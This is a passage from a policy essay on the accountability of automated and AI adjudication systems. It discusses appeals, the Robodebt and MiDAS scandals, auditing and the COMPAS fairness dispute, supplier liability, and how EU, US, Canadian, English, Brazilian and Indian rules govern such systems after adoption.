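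Finally, the reviewer must be free to decide the claim afresh. In judicial review, English courts mostly ask whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. In a lecture, Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court justice, examined where this method is not yet suited to scrutinising automated decisions (Sales (2025)). A tribunal that can reconsider the facts offers the worker more than judicial review does. Its members should read her file before the AI's draft, because judges are prone to anchoring, or staying close to the first figure or answer they see, according to research reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026). They also should not ask the same version of the system for a second opinion, since it would probably misread the letter again.

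### A right to contest or a right to a well-tested machine?

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on American due process, in addition to rules about how agencies test and run whole systems. European data protection law already contains such a right. The idea appeals partly because claimants often know things that no test of the system would reveal, as the warehouse worker knows what happened to her on the days when she tried to stand for longer.

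In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argues against a right to have a person make the decision. He concludes that accuracy, participation, reason-giving and effects on other people do not, in general, justify such a right. Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Human decisions are also an imperfect benchmark. *Man and machine* describes extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assigned the cases at random.

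The two rights would correct different errors. In the example of 10,000 refusals, appeals correct 80 of the 800 mistakes. Better testing that lowered the error rate from 8% to 6% would prevent 200 mistakes, including many that nobody would have appealed. But 600 people would still be wrongly refused, and a good average does not remedy any of their cases. One claimant could hardly enforce Huq's right alone, but an organisation representing many claimants could use it if the agency had to publish its test results.

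A benefit agency can therefore offer both. The harder disagreement is about who should hear the appeal. European law gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions. Huq's reasoning, however, seems to allow a second, independently built system to hear an appeal if it made fewer mistakes than people do. So far there is little evidence about how such a system would perform on appeals, which involve unusual and disputed facts more often than other cases do.

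### *FJL v TGO*

A South African appeal in 2026 raised the possibility that a judge had not made the decision. An acting judge in Johannesburg had ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father pursued an appeal. The judgment relied repeatedly on a case that does not exist and gave wrong references or quotations for several real ones. The father's lawyers found the errors, and a librarian confirmed them.

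Wright (2026), in *FJL v TGO*, upheld the order with a second judge's agreement and declined to discuss AI. The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it, since he had not yet had a chance to explain. She wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine".

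This does not bind other courts because the outcome did not depend on it, and it was not a ruling that AI had decided a case. The right would also be hard to enforce. Webber Wentzel points out that judges' deliberations are confidential, so a litigant can rarely discover how a judge produced a judgment. In this case, the mistakes were visible and a wealthy father had lawyers to check the references. An AI-written judgment that cited real cases might arouse no suspicion.

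Opperman addressed the errors by deciding the matter again under existing law, and reached the same result as the acting judge. India's Supreme Court was stricter that month in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which Opperman quotes. It held that a decision based on invented precedents is no decision at all, whether or not the precedents affected the outcome. The court set aside a decision that an appeal tribunal had already confirmed, so the first appeal had not fixed the problem. In August, the Gujarat High Court quashed both a tax order that relied on AI-generated case law and the appeal proceedings on it, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026).

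The Indian rule gives officials a strong reason to check their references, but it burdens people who were in the right. Under that rule, the two children might have had to wait for a new hearing to learn that they could stay at their school. Opperman's approach avoids the delay, but it requires an appeal court with the power and time to decide the case itself.

### How little review arbitration allows

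Courts give arbitrators much more room for error. American judges can set aside an award for an arbitrator's misconduct, but generally not for a mistake of law or fact. The US Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot widen the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds of review by contract. English law allows some appeals on points of law unless the parties have excluded them, but not on the arbitrator's findings of fact.

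Suppose a drafting system like the AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator misreads an invoice in a builder's case, and the human arbitrator reviews the draft, misses the mistake and signs. If the builder loses, they would usually have no remedy in court. They might have one if the arbitrator had signed without considering the case at all.

In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an award as an arbitrator's assistant, long before language models. The losing company claimed that the arbitrator had delegated his job, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role and the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment". Milo expects courts to set aside awards that arbitrators have effectively delegated to AI, and reports that a Quebec court did so in 2026 after an arbitrator cited invented cases. Milo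 thinks parties could give AI a larger role if they gave informed consent. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, is more sceptical about fully autonomous decisions, and doubts that better technology would settle whether the state should enforce them.

Courts can thus review whether the arbitrator made the decision, but usually not whether it was right. Parties who want mistakes corrected have to agree beforehand on a way to do so, such as an appeal to a second panel of arbitrators, which some institutions offer.

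### Robodebt

Tribunals can correct every case they hear without stopping the errors. Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software, which used simple arithmetic rather than AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

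Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits in the other six, when she earned nothing. Averaging her income over the year would give her A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden earnings while on benefits. Unless she could produce better evidence, such as old payslips, the agency could demand that she repay money she did not owe.

In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, and it went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem had no ruling to cite. An appeal would have gone to a level that published its decisions. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The following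 year it promised to refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions with wider implications.

### Reopening similar cases

To avoid repeating this, an agency needs a rule that a successful appeal triggers a search for other cases with the same error. The tribunal or the agency has to record why the appeal succeeded. If the warehouse worker won because she produced a new scan of her back, her result is little evidence of errors in other cases. If she won because the system took "at most twenty minutes" to mean "at least twenty minutes", it may have made the same mistake for everyone whose doctor used similar words.

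The agency can then search its stored files for such phrases, rerun the matching files on the version of the system that made the decisions, and have officers read the claims it finds. Suppose the search turns up 900 past refusals and officers find that 600 were wrong. To see whether the search missed any, they could check 300 of the other refusals at random. If none of them has the fault, it probably affects no more than 1% of those other refusals.

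The agency should correct the 600 refusals itself. If it only invited these people to reapply, and one in ten did, it would help 60 of them, which is no better than waiting for appeals. Where the same fault has led to wrong grants, the agency can stop future payments after giving notice. Demanding the money back would make claimants pay for a mistake they could not have seen.

Reopening a case is harder when both parties are private. A company that won a debt case may have relied on the judgment for years, and courts protect final judgments partly for that reason. A legislature could give courts a limited power to reopen cases that share a proven software fault, with a deadline that runs from the fault's discovery. In American arbitration, a party normally has three months to ask a court to set an award aside, so a fault found in another case a year later comes too late. Other losing parties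 may not hear of the fault, because awards are often confidential. The institution that runs the system knows which awards came from the faulty version, and it could at least agree in advance to tell the parties and offer them a new decision if both consent.

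## Who audits an approved system, and who answers for its failures?

An agency can reopen 600 wrong refusals only after somebody has found the fault that caused them, and that person may have no power to make the agency act. An audit is an examination of a system and its records, against stated criteria, by people who did not build it. The auditors may work for the supplier, for the agency or court that uses the system, or for neither.

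### Three kinds of auditor

A separate team at the supplier can inspect everything, including the training data, the instructions and abandoned versions. Vadlamani and colleagues call this white-box access. Such a team may discover why a system reads "at most twenty minutes" as "at least twenty minutes", while other auditors may learn only that it does. But the supplier loses business if the audit goes badly, and the team typically fails by reporting accurately on a convenient question, such as how much time the system saves.

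The agency or court has the real case files, the officers' corrections and the complaints, but it may know very little about the software. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who used public records requests to ask 42 American agencies about six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, could supply the algorithm and details of its development. Most of the others had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success. An agency in that position can't audit much beyond its own paperwork. The agency also has a reputation to protect, which can lead it to publish a flattering figure, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did.

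Outside auditors are the most independent, unless the supplier pays them. When their audits fail, it is usually because they saw too little or arrived too late. A government auditor can often demand records, while a contracted firm sees what its contract allows. Researchers and journalists usually have to work from the system's outputs or from public data.

Each kind of auditor lacks something, so Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would combine audit units inside agencies with outside government auditors and a central office for the systems that affect people most. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, propose a new US Office of Government Integrity to oversee government systems and disclose their misuse. Auditors should also choose the files they review, because an outside auditor's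 independence does little good if the agency picks, say, 300 decisions and leaves out those under appeal.

### What an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version history | Match each decision to the model, instructions, reference material and settings behind it |
| Inputs and outputs | Check what the system received, including the scan of the doctor's letter, and what it produced |
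| Overrides | See how often officers changed a result, and how long they spent on each file |
| Complaints and appeals | Look for the same fault in many cases |
| Test access | Run new files and paired cases on the version in use |
| Past approval papers | Compare the system's present work with what the experts examined |

Gaps in these records are findings too. If the agency can't say which version of the system was used to refuse the warehouse worker, the auditor can report that without knowing whether the refusal was right. Time stamps are especially useful because they can show, for example, that an officer signed forty drafts in an hour, an average of ninety seconds each. Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

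### Trade secrets, privacy and judicial independence

Suppliers may refuse access by claiming that their models are trade secrets. Cohen and colleagues point out that the trade secrecy exception in the US Freedom of Information Act covers technical information about the tools that agencies buy. Courts can be even harder to examine. When Brauneis and Goodman asked sixteen courts about a risk assessment tool, only one provided any information, and most of the others claimed to be exempt. In *Loomis*, the courts never established how COMPAS used the defendant's gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that Wisconsin had left that choice to the supplier.

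Caputo proposes a protective order that lets the judge and the challenger's experts see the material but keeps it from the public. An agency can avoid much of this dispute over access by writing audit rights into the contract before it pays. Auditors can also find many faults without seeing secret material. For example, they need only test access and some doctors' letters to show that a system misreads such letters.

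Privacy protections can make it harder to audit a system for bias. An auditor rarely needs the worker's name, but does need her race, sex or nationality, which are among the first fields a cautious privacy officer would delete. The agency can instead let auditors work on its own computers and publish only totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified.

Audits can also put pressure on judges. Caputo proposes monitoring how often each official overrides the AI, since an official who never does so may not be reviewing anything. That is reasonable for benefit officers, but a judge who knows that a ministry counts how often she departs from the AI's recommendations may start to follow them more. China's FaXin alerts already create this danger. A body within the judiciary could keep the figures for individual judges and publish only totals for each court, though the public would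 then have to trust judges to supervise one another.

Open testing, which Volokh favoured, would let anyone look for faults, including litigants who want to exploit them. Caputo accepts that sophisticated parties will be better at exploiting government systems, but argues that they already dominate dealings with agencies, so new tools might still help ordinary people more. This is plausible for software that explains a decision, but less plausible for an AI adjudicator, because a rich litigant can rehearse a case on it.

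A compromise is to give approved auditors and claimants' organisations a copy of the system to test, log their queries, and let them publish each fault once the agency has repaired it or 90 days have passed. Without the deadline, an agency could keep a fault secret by never fixing it.

### The COMPAS dispute

Two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. ProPublica, an American news organisation, argued that COMPAS was unfair because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues report that the auditing tool AVOIR confirmed both claims.

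The invented figures below show how that can happen. Reoffending means a new arrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Rated high, among those who did not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
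| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

This tool will pass an audit of calibration because a high rating means a 60% risk in both groups, but it will fail an audit of error rates because harmless people in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high rating as those in the other group.

Better data would not settle the matter. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-rated people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low. The share of harmless people whom it rates high is then

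*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*)

If a high rating is right equally often in both groups (*v*) but the base rate (*p*) differs, the false positive rate (*f*) and the miss rate (*m*) can't both match across the groups, unless a high rating is never wrong. A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but a high rating would then mean a different risk in each.

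The choice of audit criterion depends on what the court uses the score for. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the chance of being locked up anyway. Someone with authority over the system has to choose the criterion and publish it before the audit, or each side will pick the one that suits it.

Both audits also rely on arrests, which Mukundan and colleagues note reflect surveillance as well as offending, so some of the difference between 40% and 30% may be due to policing. PATTERN overpredicts risk for some racial groups, so it fails even the calibration test that COMPAS's developer preferred.

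Benefit agencies face the same choice. In each of two regions, 8% of refusals might be wrong, yet eligible claimants in one region could be twice as likely to be refused as those in the other.

### Caputo's dossier

Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants American agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on every AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would describe the system's role and data, its measured performance for different groups and types of case, and attempts to make it fail. It would also include a monitoring plan, a log of changes, and the names of the responsible officials, and would note anything the supplier refuses to disclose. Systems with little effect on people would need only a short dossier.

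The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the documents courts use to review an agency's action. The warehouse worker's lawyer could then argue that the agency never tested the system on handwritten letters, and point out that the dossier contains no such result. If an update materially changed the outcomes, the reasoning or the people affected, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects.

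In return, agencies would get what Caputo calls "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, monitored the system and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw, but not by arguing generally that AI is untrustworthy.

Agencies may produce the documents and skip the scrutiny, a problem already seen in the veterans' board's quality reviews. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, notes doubts about whether algorithmic audits and impact assessments work. He also warns that new procedures can weaken a government that already lacks vigour, and that well-funded parties exploit them more readily than poor ones. Cohen and colleagues, who favour stronger oversight, agree that extra process can delay the help people need.

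Caputo raises this objection himself. His main answer is that one audit of a system covers all the decisions it makes, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. He says his proposal fails if it doesn't. The argument is strongest for large agencies. If the dossier and audit take 2,000 hours a year, they take about two and a half minutes per claim at an agency with 50,000 claims, but four hours per claim at a tribunal that hears 500.

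An inexpensive audit may reveal little about how well a system decides cases. Courts could reduce that risk by granting the presumption only if an outsider had drawn a random sample of decisions, had experts decide those cases again, and put the raw counts in the dossier. A judge wouldn't need to understand the model to check that these steps were taken.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2011 and started using it in October 2013. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, managed the project, and FAST Enterprises built the software. In 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled in a lawsuit by accused claimants. Its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes the state's request for proposals, which required a system that could decide every type of issue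 "without staff intervention". The central flaw was in writing before anyone built the system, which is a reason not to expect too much from documents alone.

MiDAS used logic trees, or fixed sequences of rules, rather than machine learning. When it flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, failing to return the form or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

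The system also spread earnings evenly over time, much as Robodebt did, so people who lost their jobs partway through a quarter could seem to have earned money while unemployed and hidden it.

A finding became final if the person did not contest it within 30 days, and the state could then take their tax refunds and wages. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an earlier appeal in the lawsuit, records the claim that most people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed.

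The state's Auditor General published a report on MiDAS in June 2015, 20 months after the system launched. In August the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud findings. The director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules.

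#### The error rate on review

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a first, partial review found 93% of the system's fraud findings to be wrong, which is still the figure people usually quote. The full review was somewhat less damning. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

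| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Nearly half of the findings were not upheld even when an investigator was involved. Comparing the two rows doesn't show exactly how much difference investigators made, because the cases referred to them may have been different from the start. Another 4,955 cases, only about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals.

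People could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly treated it as intentional fraud. An unanswered questionnaire can hardly establish intent. The difference between an overpayment and fraud was serious for the people accused. The Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reported that the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

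Engstrom complains that critics of government AI keep returning to MiDAS, and argues that studying a wider range of tools would teach more. He is right about the error rate, which doesn't show how often a modern language model would misjudge a claim. But MiDAS is still relevant to accountability, because it led to nearly nine years of litigation over who was responsible, and the same four parties will be involved when an agency buys a better system.

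### Dividing the responsibility

The purchasing body bears the largest share of responsibility because it decides what the system may do and can switch it off. In Michigan, the agency had also received warnings. Its head of policy testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that the agency did not follow his advice. CSG had recommended a questionnaire that plainly told people they faced a fraud inquiry, but the agency did not adopt it. The agency did adopt CSG's recommendation to spread earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

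The supplier answers for what it built and promised. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The district court rejected this defence because it protects a company that relies on the law as it stands, and Michigan law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims. FAST had also agreed to share some of the work of making the system comply with the law.

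Expert advisers can be responsible too. CSG said that the agency had made the decisions, but the court compared CSG to a probation officer whose recommendation a sentencing judge naturally follows. It let the claim continue because there was enough evidence that CSG's advice had contributed to the harm. Neither ruling established that a company was liable. The claimants dropped the case in January 2024 after a settlement (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*).

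CSG did far more than a typical approving expert, since it helped write the specification and ran the project office. A panel that grades 100 back injury decisions contributes little to the harm if the agency later uses the system to detect fraud. But if the panel overlooks a fault in the files it graded and recommends approval, it should bear some of the blame, even though the agency had the final say.

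An official's signature on an automated decision may provide less accountability than it seems to. The director's name appeared under "authorized by" on the questionnaires and fraud findings that MiDAS sent out. The state moved her to "special projects" in January 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that she and the head of policy had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case clearly required more. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

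An officer who signs individual drafts should answer for mistakes that a careful person could have caught in the time available. If the agency allows four minutes for a 55-page file, it should answer for the mistakes that a careful officer would miss in that time.

#### Is expert approval a defence?

Under the district court's reasoning, an expert panel's approval would not have made FAST lawful, because a panel can't change what the law requires. Approval is more relevant to whether someone took reasonable care. An agency that had competent people test its system was more careful than one that didn't. But the approval should count as evidence of care only for the version and task the experts examined, and only until the agency learns of a fault. After Michigan's staff had warned the director, no earlier approval could have justified continuing to use the system.

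If others are to rely on an approval even that far, the reviewers should publish their reasons, including the number of files they read and the errors they found. They should declare who paid them and whether they hope to work for the supplier. Their report should state the limits of the approval in terms that an officer can apply, such as "typed back injury claims, drafts only". It should also give an expiry date, because without one the reviewers' silence looks like continued approval.

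Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document that links each claim about a system to its evidence and permitted uses. They would require in advance that if the evidence fails, the institution must narrow the use, find better evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected.

Reviewers should not have to pay for every later error made by a system they approved. Few would accept a fee for 100 hours of work if it came with liability for 50,000 decisions a year, and those who did would have little reason to approve anything. But reviewers who hide a conflict of interest or a bad test result should be liable for the harm that follows.

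### Remedies against institutions and suppliers

Withdrawal was the fastest remedy in Michigan, but it took 22 months. The agency withdrew only the automatic fraud decisions and kept the rest of the system. This made sense because it stopped the worst decisions without stopping everyone's benefits, but it did nothing for people the system had already accused. In November 2026, the agency replaced its 14-year-old platform with a new one, MiUI (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

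Court orders can reach both past and future cases. In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a separate federal lawsuit. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the terms. Trained staff would review potential fraud cases, and the agency would send notices by post as well as email and delay collection during appeals. The agency already did most of this, but the agreement made these practices harder to abandon.

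A judge who finds a system unlawful must also decide what to do with its earlier decisions. Caputo warns that cancelling all of them could leave the status of millions of people unresolved, including many whom the fault did not affect. He would often have the judge send the matter back to the agency while leaving the decisions in force, or order a specific repair. But he accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the system has systematically refused eligible people. In Michigan, reversing every fraud finding at once would have brought quick relief in about 44,000 cases, but it would also have cleared some people who had committed fraud.

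Damages, which came last, compensate people for harm that remains after a decision is corrected, such as a lost home or a bankruptcy. Claimants sued the state in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, so many of those affected in the first 17 months got nothing from it. In 2022 the same court held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the two exceptions are when the constitution has given enforcement to another branch of government and when another branch already provides an adequate remedy.

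The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share it, with payments due in early 2024, over ten years after MiDAS went into use. The average share was less than $6,700 before any legal fees, and the recipients were about 6% of the 49,910 people whose cases the state had reviewed. Separately, in 2017 the agency had begun refunding $20.8 million, or roughly $470 per reversed finding. Taxpayers fund both sums, so damages against a state may do little to discipline the people who chose the system.

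Contract penalties make the supplier pay for errors without requiring claimants to sue. Suppose a supplier guarantees an error rate of at most 3% and owes $200 for each wrong decision above that. An outside auditor checks 1,000 random decisions and finds serious errors in 60. The estimated rate is 6%, which implies 1,500 extra errors in a caseload of 50,000 and a penalty of $300,000. The supplier will object that the sample may overstate the error rate by chance. Basing the penalty on the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 4.7%, would reduce it to $170,000 and make it harder to dispute.

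The supplier's penalty has to be based on errors found in a random sample of decisions. If the supplier paid only for errors that happened to come to light, it would profit from keeping them hidden. The contract should also exclude from the penalty any errors the agency caused, such as those from instructions it wrote, or the supplier will charge more to cover them. The penalty money goes to the agency that bought the system unless the contract says it goes to the claimants.

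## What do current rules require after adoption?

Under most current rules, courts and agencies have clearer duties before they adopt an AI adjudicator than afterwards. The rules also differ in legal force, which affects who can enforce them.

Two of the main texts are binding law. The European Union's AI Act carries fines, but its duties for AI adjudicators do not apply until December 2027. In Brazil, courts must follow Resolution 615, which their supervisory body, the National Council of Justice, adopted in 2025.

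Two others are instructions that a government gives its own officials. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issues the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Officials have to obey them, but the warehouse worker generally could not sue an agency just for breaking one of these instructions.

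Judges have also written policies for themselves. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary addresses its October 2026 statement to senior judges who work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. In India, the High Court of Kerala issued a policy for its district courts in 2025 and can discipline those who break it.

| | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | US M-25-21 | Canada's directive | English statement | Brazil's Resolution 615 | Kerala's policy |
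|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that assists courts or arbitrators, or decides benefits | Federal agencies' AI, where it is a principal basis for significant decisions | Federal decisions that software makes or helps to make | AI that judges use, or others use for them | AI in the courts | AI in district courts |
| Review before use | Supplier assesses itself; public bodies assess effects on rights | Agency tests the system and assesses its impact | Impact questionnaire; peer review from level 2 | Steering group clears each tool and use | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | Only approved tools |
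| Monitoring | Supplier follows a plan; user watches for risks | Continued testing and periodic human review | Scheduled checks of outcomes | Continuing review of the approach | Continuing monitoring and audits | Log of every use |
| Updates | New assessment after a substantial modification | Agency keeps its assessment current | New assessment if function or scope changes | New products and uses need clearance | Part of monitoring | No separate rule |
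| Notice and appeal | Notice and explanation; appeals under national law | Human review and appeal where appropriate | Notice, reasons and routes of appeal | Ordinary appeal | Ordinary appeal; judge chooses whether to mention generative AI | Ordinary appeal |
| Power to suspend | User must stop if it sees a serious risk; authorities can order withdrawal | Agency must stop non-compliant use unless it grants a waiver | Department, under Treasury Board oversight | Judiciary, through the steering group | Court must drop a system whose bias it cannot remove | High court controls approval |
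| Enforcement | National authorities; EU AI Office for some suppliers | Agency AI chiefs and the White House budget office | Departments and the Treasury Board | The judiciary itself | National Council of Justice | High court |

### Which systems the rules cover

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that make a system high-risk. The list includes AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, which would cover the warehouse worker's claim.

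The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a European Commission help page, gives examples of high-risk software for courts, including software that drafts the reasoning of a judgment and software that drafts small-claims decisions from templates. A supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into harmless modules, because the classification depends on what the modules do together.

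Software that transcribes hearings is not high-risk, and neither is software that builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it. The classification depends on what the supplier intends the system to do, not on how much harm a mistake could cause. The Service Desk accepts that transcription errors may affect people's rights. If a transcript turned "at most twenty minutes" into "at least twenty minutes", a judge could reach the wrong result even though no high-risk system was involved. Scottish Legal News reports that English judges' pilots also focused on lower-risk uses, including transcription and chronologies.

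Courts may not accept all of these distinctions. The European Commission explained its interpretation in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Brazil's Resolution 615 treats software that writes supporting text for a judge's decision as low-risk if the judge supervises it and settles the final version. Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS could therefore face lighter duties in Brazil than it would in Europe. Brazil's rule relies heavily on human review, which added little accuracy in the Los Angeles experiment.

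The rules also differ in how they define AI. The AI Act leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Robodebt or MiDAS. Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including rule-based software. The Canadian definition is better for adjudication because a false fraud accusation does as much harm when the software is simple.

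Under the AI Act, a court that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for drafting judgments may become the "provider" of a high-risk system, and so take on a supplier's duties without intending to. The original supplier must then give the court documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the court could have to meet all of a provider's duties with little of the information it needs.

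### The European timetable

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. For AI used in courts, arbitration and benefits, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in certain regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

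If a supplier puts a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the benefit agency launched its system in November 2027 and kept the same design, it could decide about 133,000 claims between the start of the duties and that deadline.

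The exemption covers a type and model of system, so once a supplier has lawfully put one copy into service, it can sell others with the same design under it. Arbitration institutions are usually private bodies, so the 2030 deadline would not normally apply to systems made for them. If the design of such a system never changed significantly, the high-risk duties might never apply.

Because a redesign can end the exemption, suppliers have a reason to leave old designs alone. If fixing a fault that causes 1,000 wrong refusals a year requires such a redesign, the supplier has to pay for full compliance as well as the repair, and may prefer to patch the instructions. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to avoid sudden duties that could force courts to switch off useful systems, but a fixed deadline for compliance for every adjudication system would also have achieved this.

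### Who examines a system before use

Under the AI Act, the supplier of an AI adjudicator for courts or benefits checks for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and outside experts do not have to approve it. Before using the system, a public body must assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights. The supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

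In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 requires the agency using a high-impact system to test it in conditions that reflect real use and to write an impact assessment that includes an independent review. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the agency can test it by sending it questions and examining the answers. The memorandum applies only to federal executive agencies, so it does not bind Michigan's benefit agency or federal judges.

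Canada comes closest to requiring expert approval through its peer reviews. A department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. An outsider can then see whether the reviewers tested the system or only read the supplier's figures.

In England, judges may use only approved tools. According to Rose, these must keep data in the UK, provide enterprise-level data protection and have web access disabled. Disabling web access reduces the risk of leaks, but the model may then rely on an outdated statute unless the court supplies the current text. Disabling it may still be better, since Prior and colleagues found that models with web search tended to apply new law to old facts.

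None of these rules requires a blind panel test, so an agency could meet all of its duties before launch without learning whether experts would prefer its officers' decisions to the system's.

### Monitoring after launch

The AI Act requires the supplier to follow a written monitoring plan for as long as the system is in use. The Commission was originally supposed to prescribe a template for these plans, but under the amended Act it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. One reason the European Union gave for the change was flexibility for suppliers. A supplier could therefore choose to monitor complaints and response times, which are easy to count, and seldom ask experts to decide claims again.

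The agency must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which is barely long enough for the warehouse worker, who appeals in spring against a refusal from the previous autumn. If an agency kept its logs only for the minimum period and discovered a fault after two years, it could not find everyone affected.

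The 2026 amendments remove one obstacle to bias audits. Previously, a cautious privacy officer might have refused to let an agency process data on race or health to check a system for discrimination. The amended Act allows this if the check is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymous data, would not be enough. But it does not require the agency to look for bias, and it bars other parties from accessing the data. An outside auditor might therefore have to write the tests and let the agency's staff run them.

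M-25-21 requires continued testing and periodic human review, while Canada requires departments to check outcomes on a schedule. Neither specifies how many decisions someone must review. Congress requires more for PATTERN, which must be revalidated every year, and this revalidation has measured error rates and revealed evidence of racial differences. A general duty to monitor may lead only to a statement that monitoring took place.

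Kerala's policy requires courts to log each use of AI, including which tool they used and how a person checked the output. The log would help an auditor find the cases affected by a faulty tool. Brazil requires courts to record the use of generative AI internally, even when the judge doesn't mention it in the decision. These records don't measure a tool's error rate, but auditors need them to know which decisions to sample when estimating it.

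### When an update triggers another review

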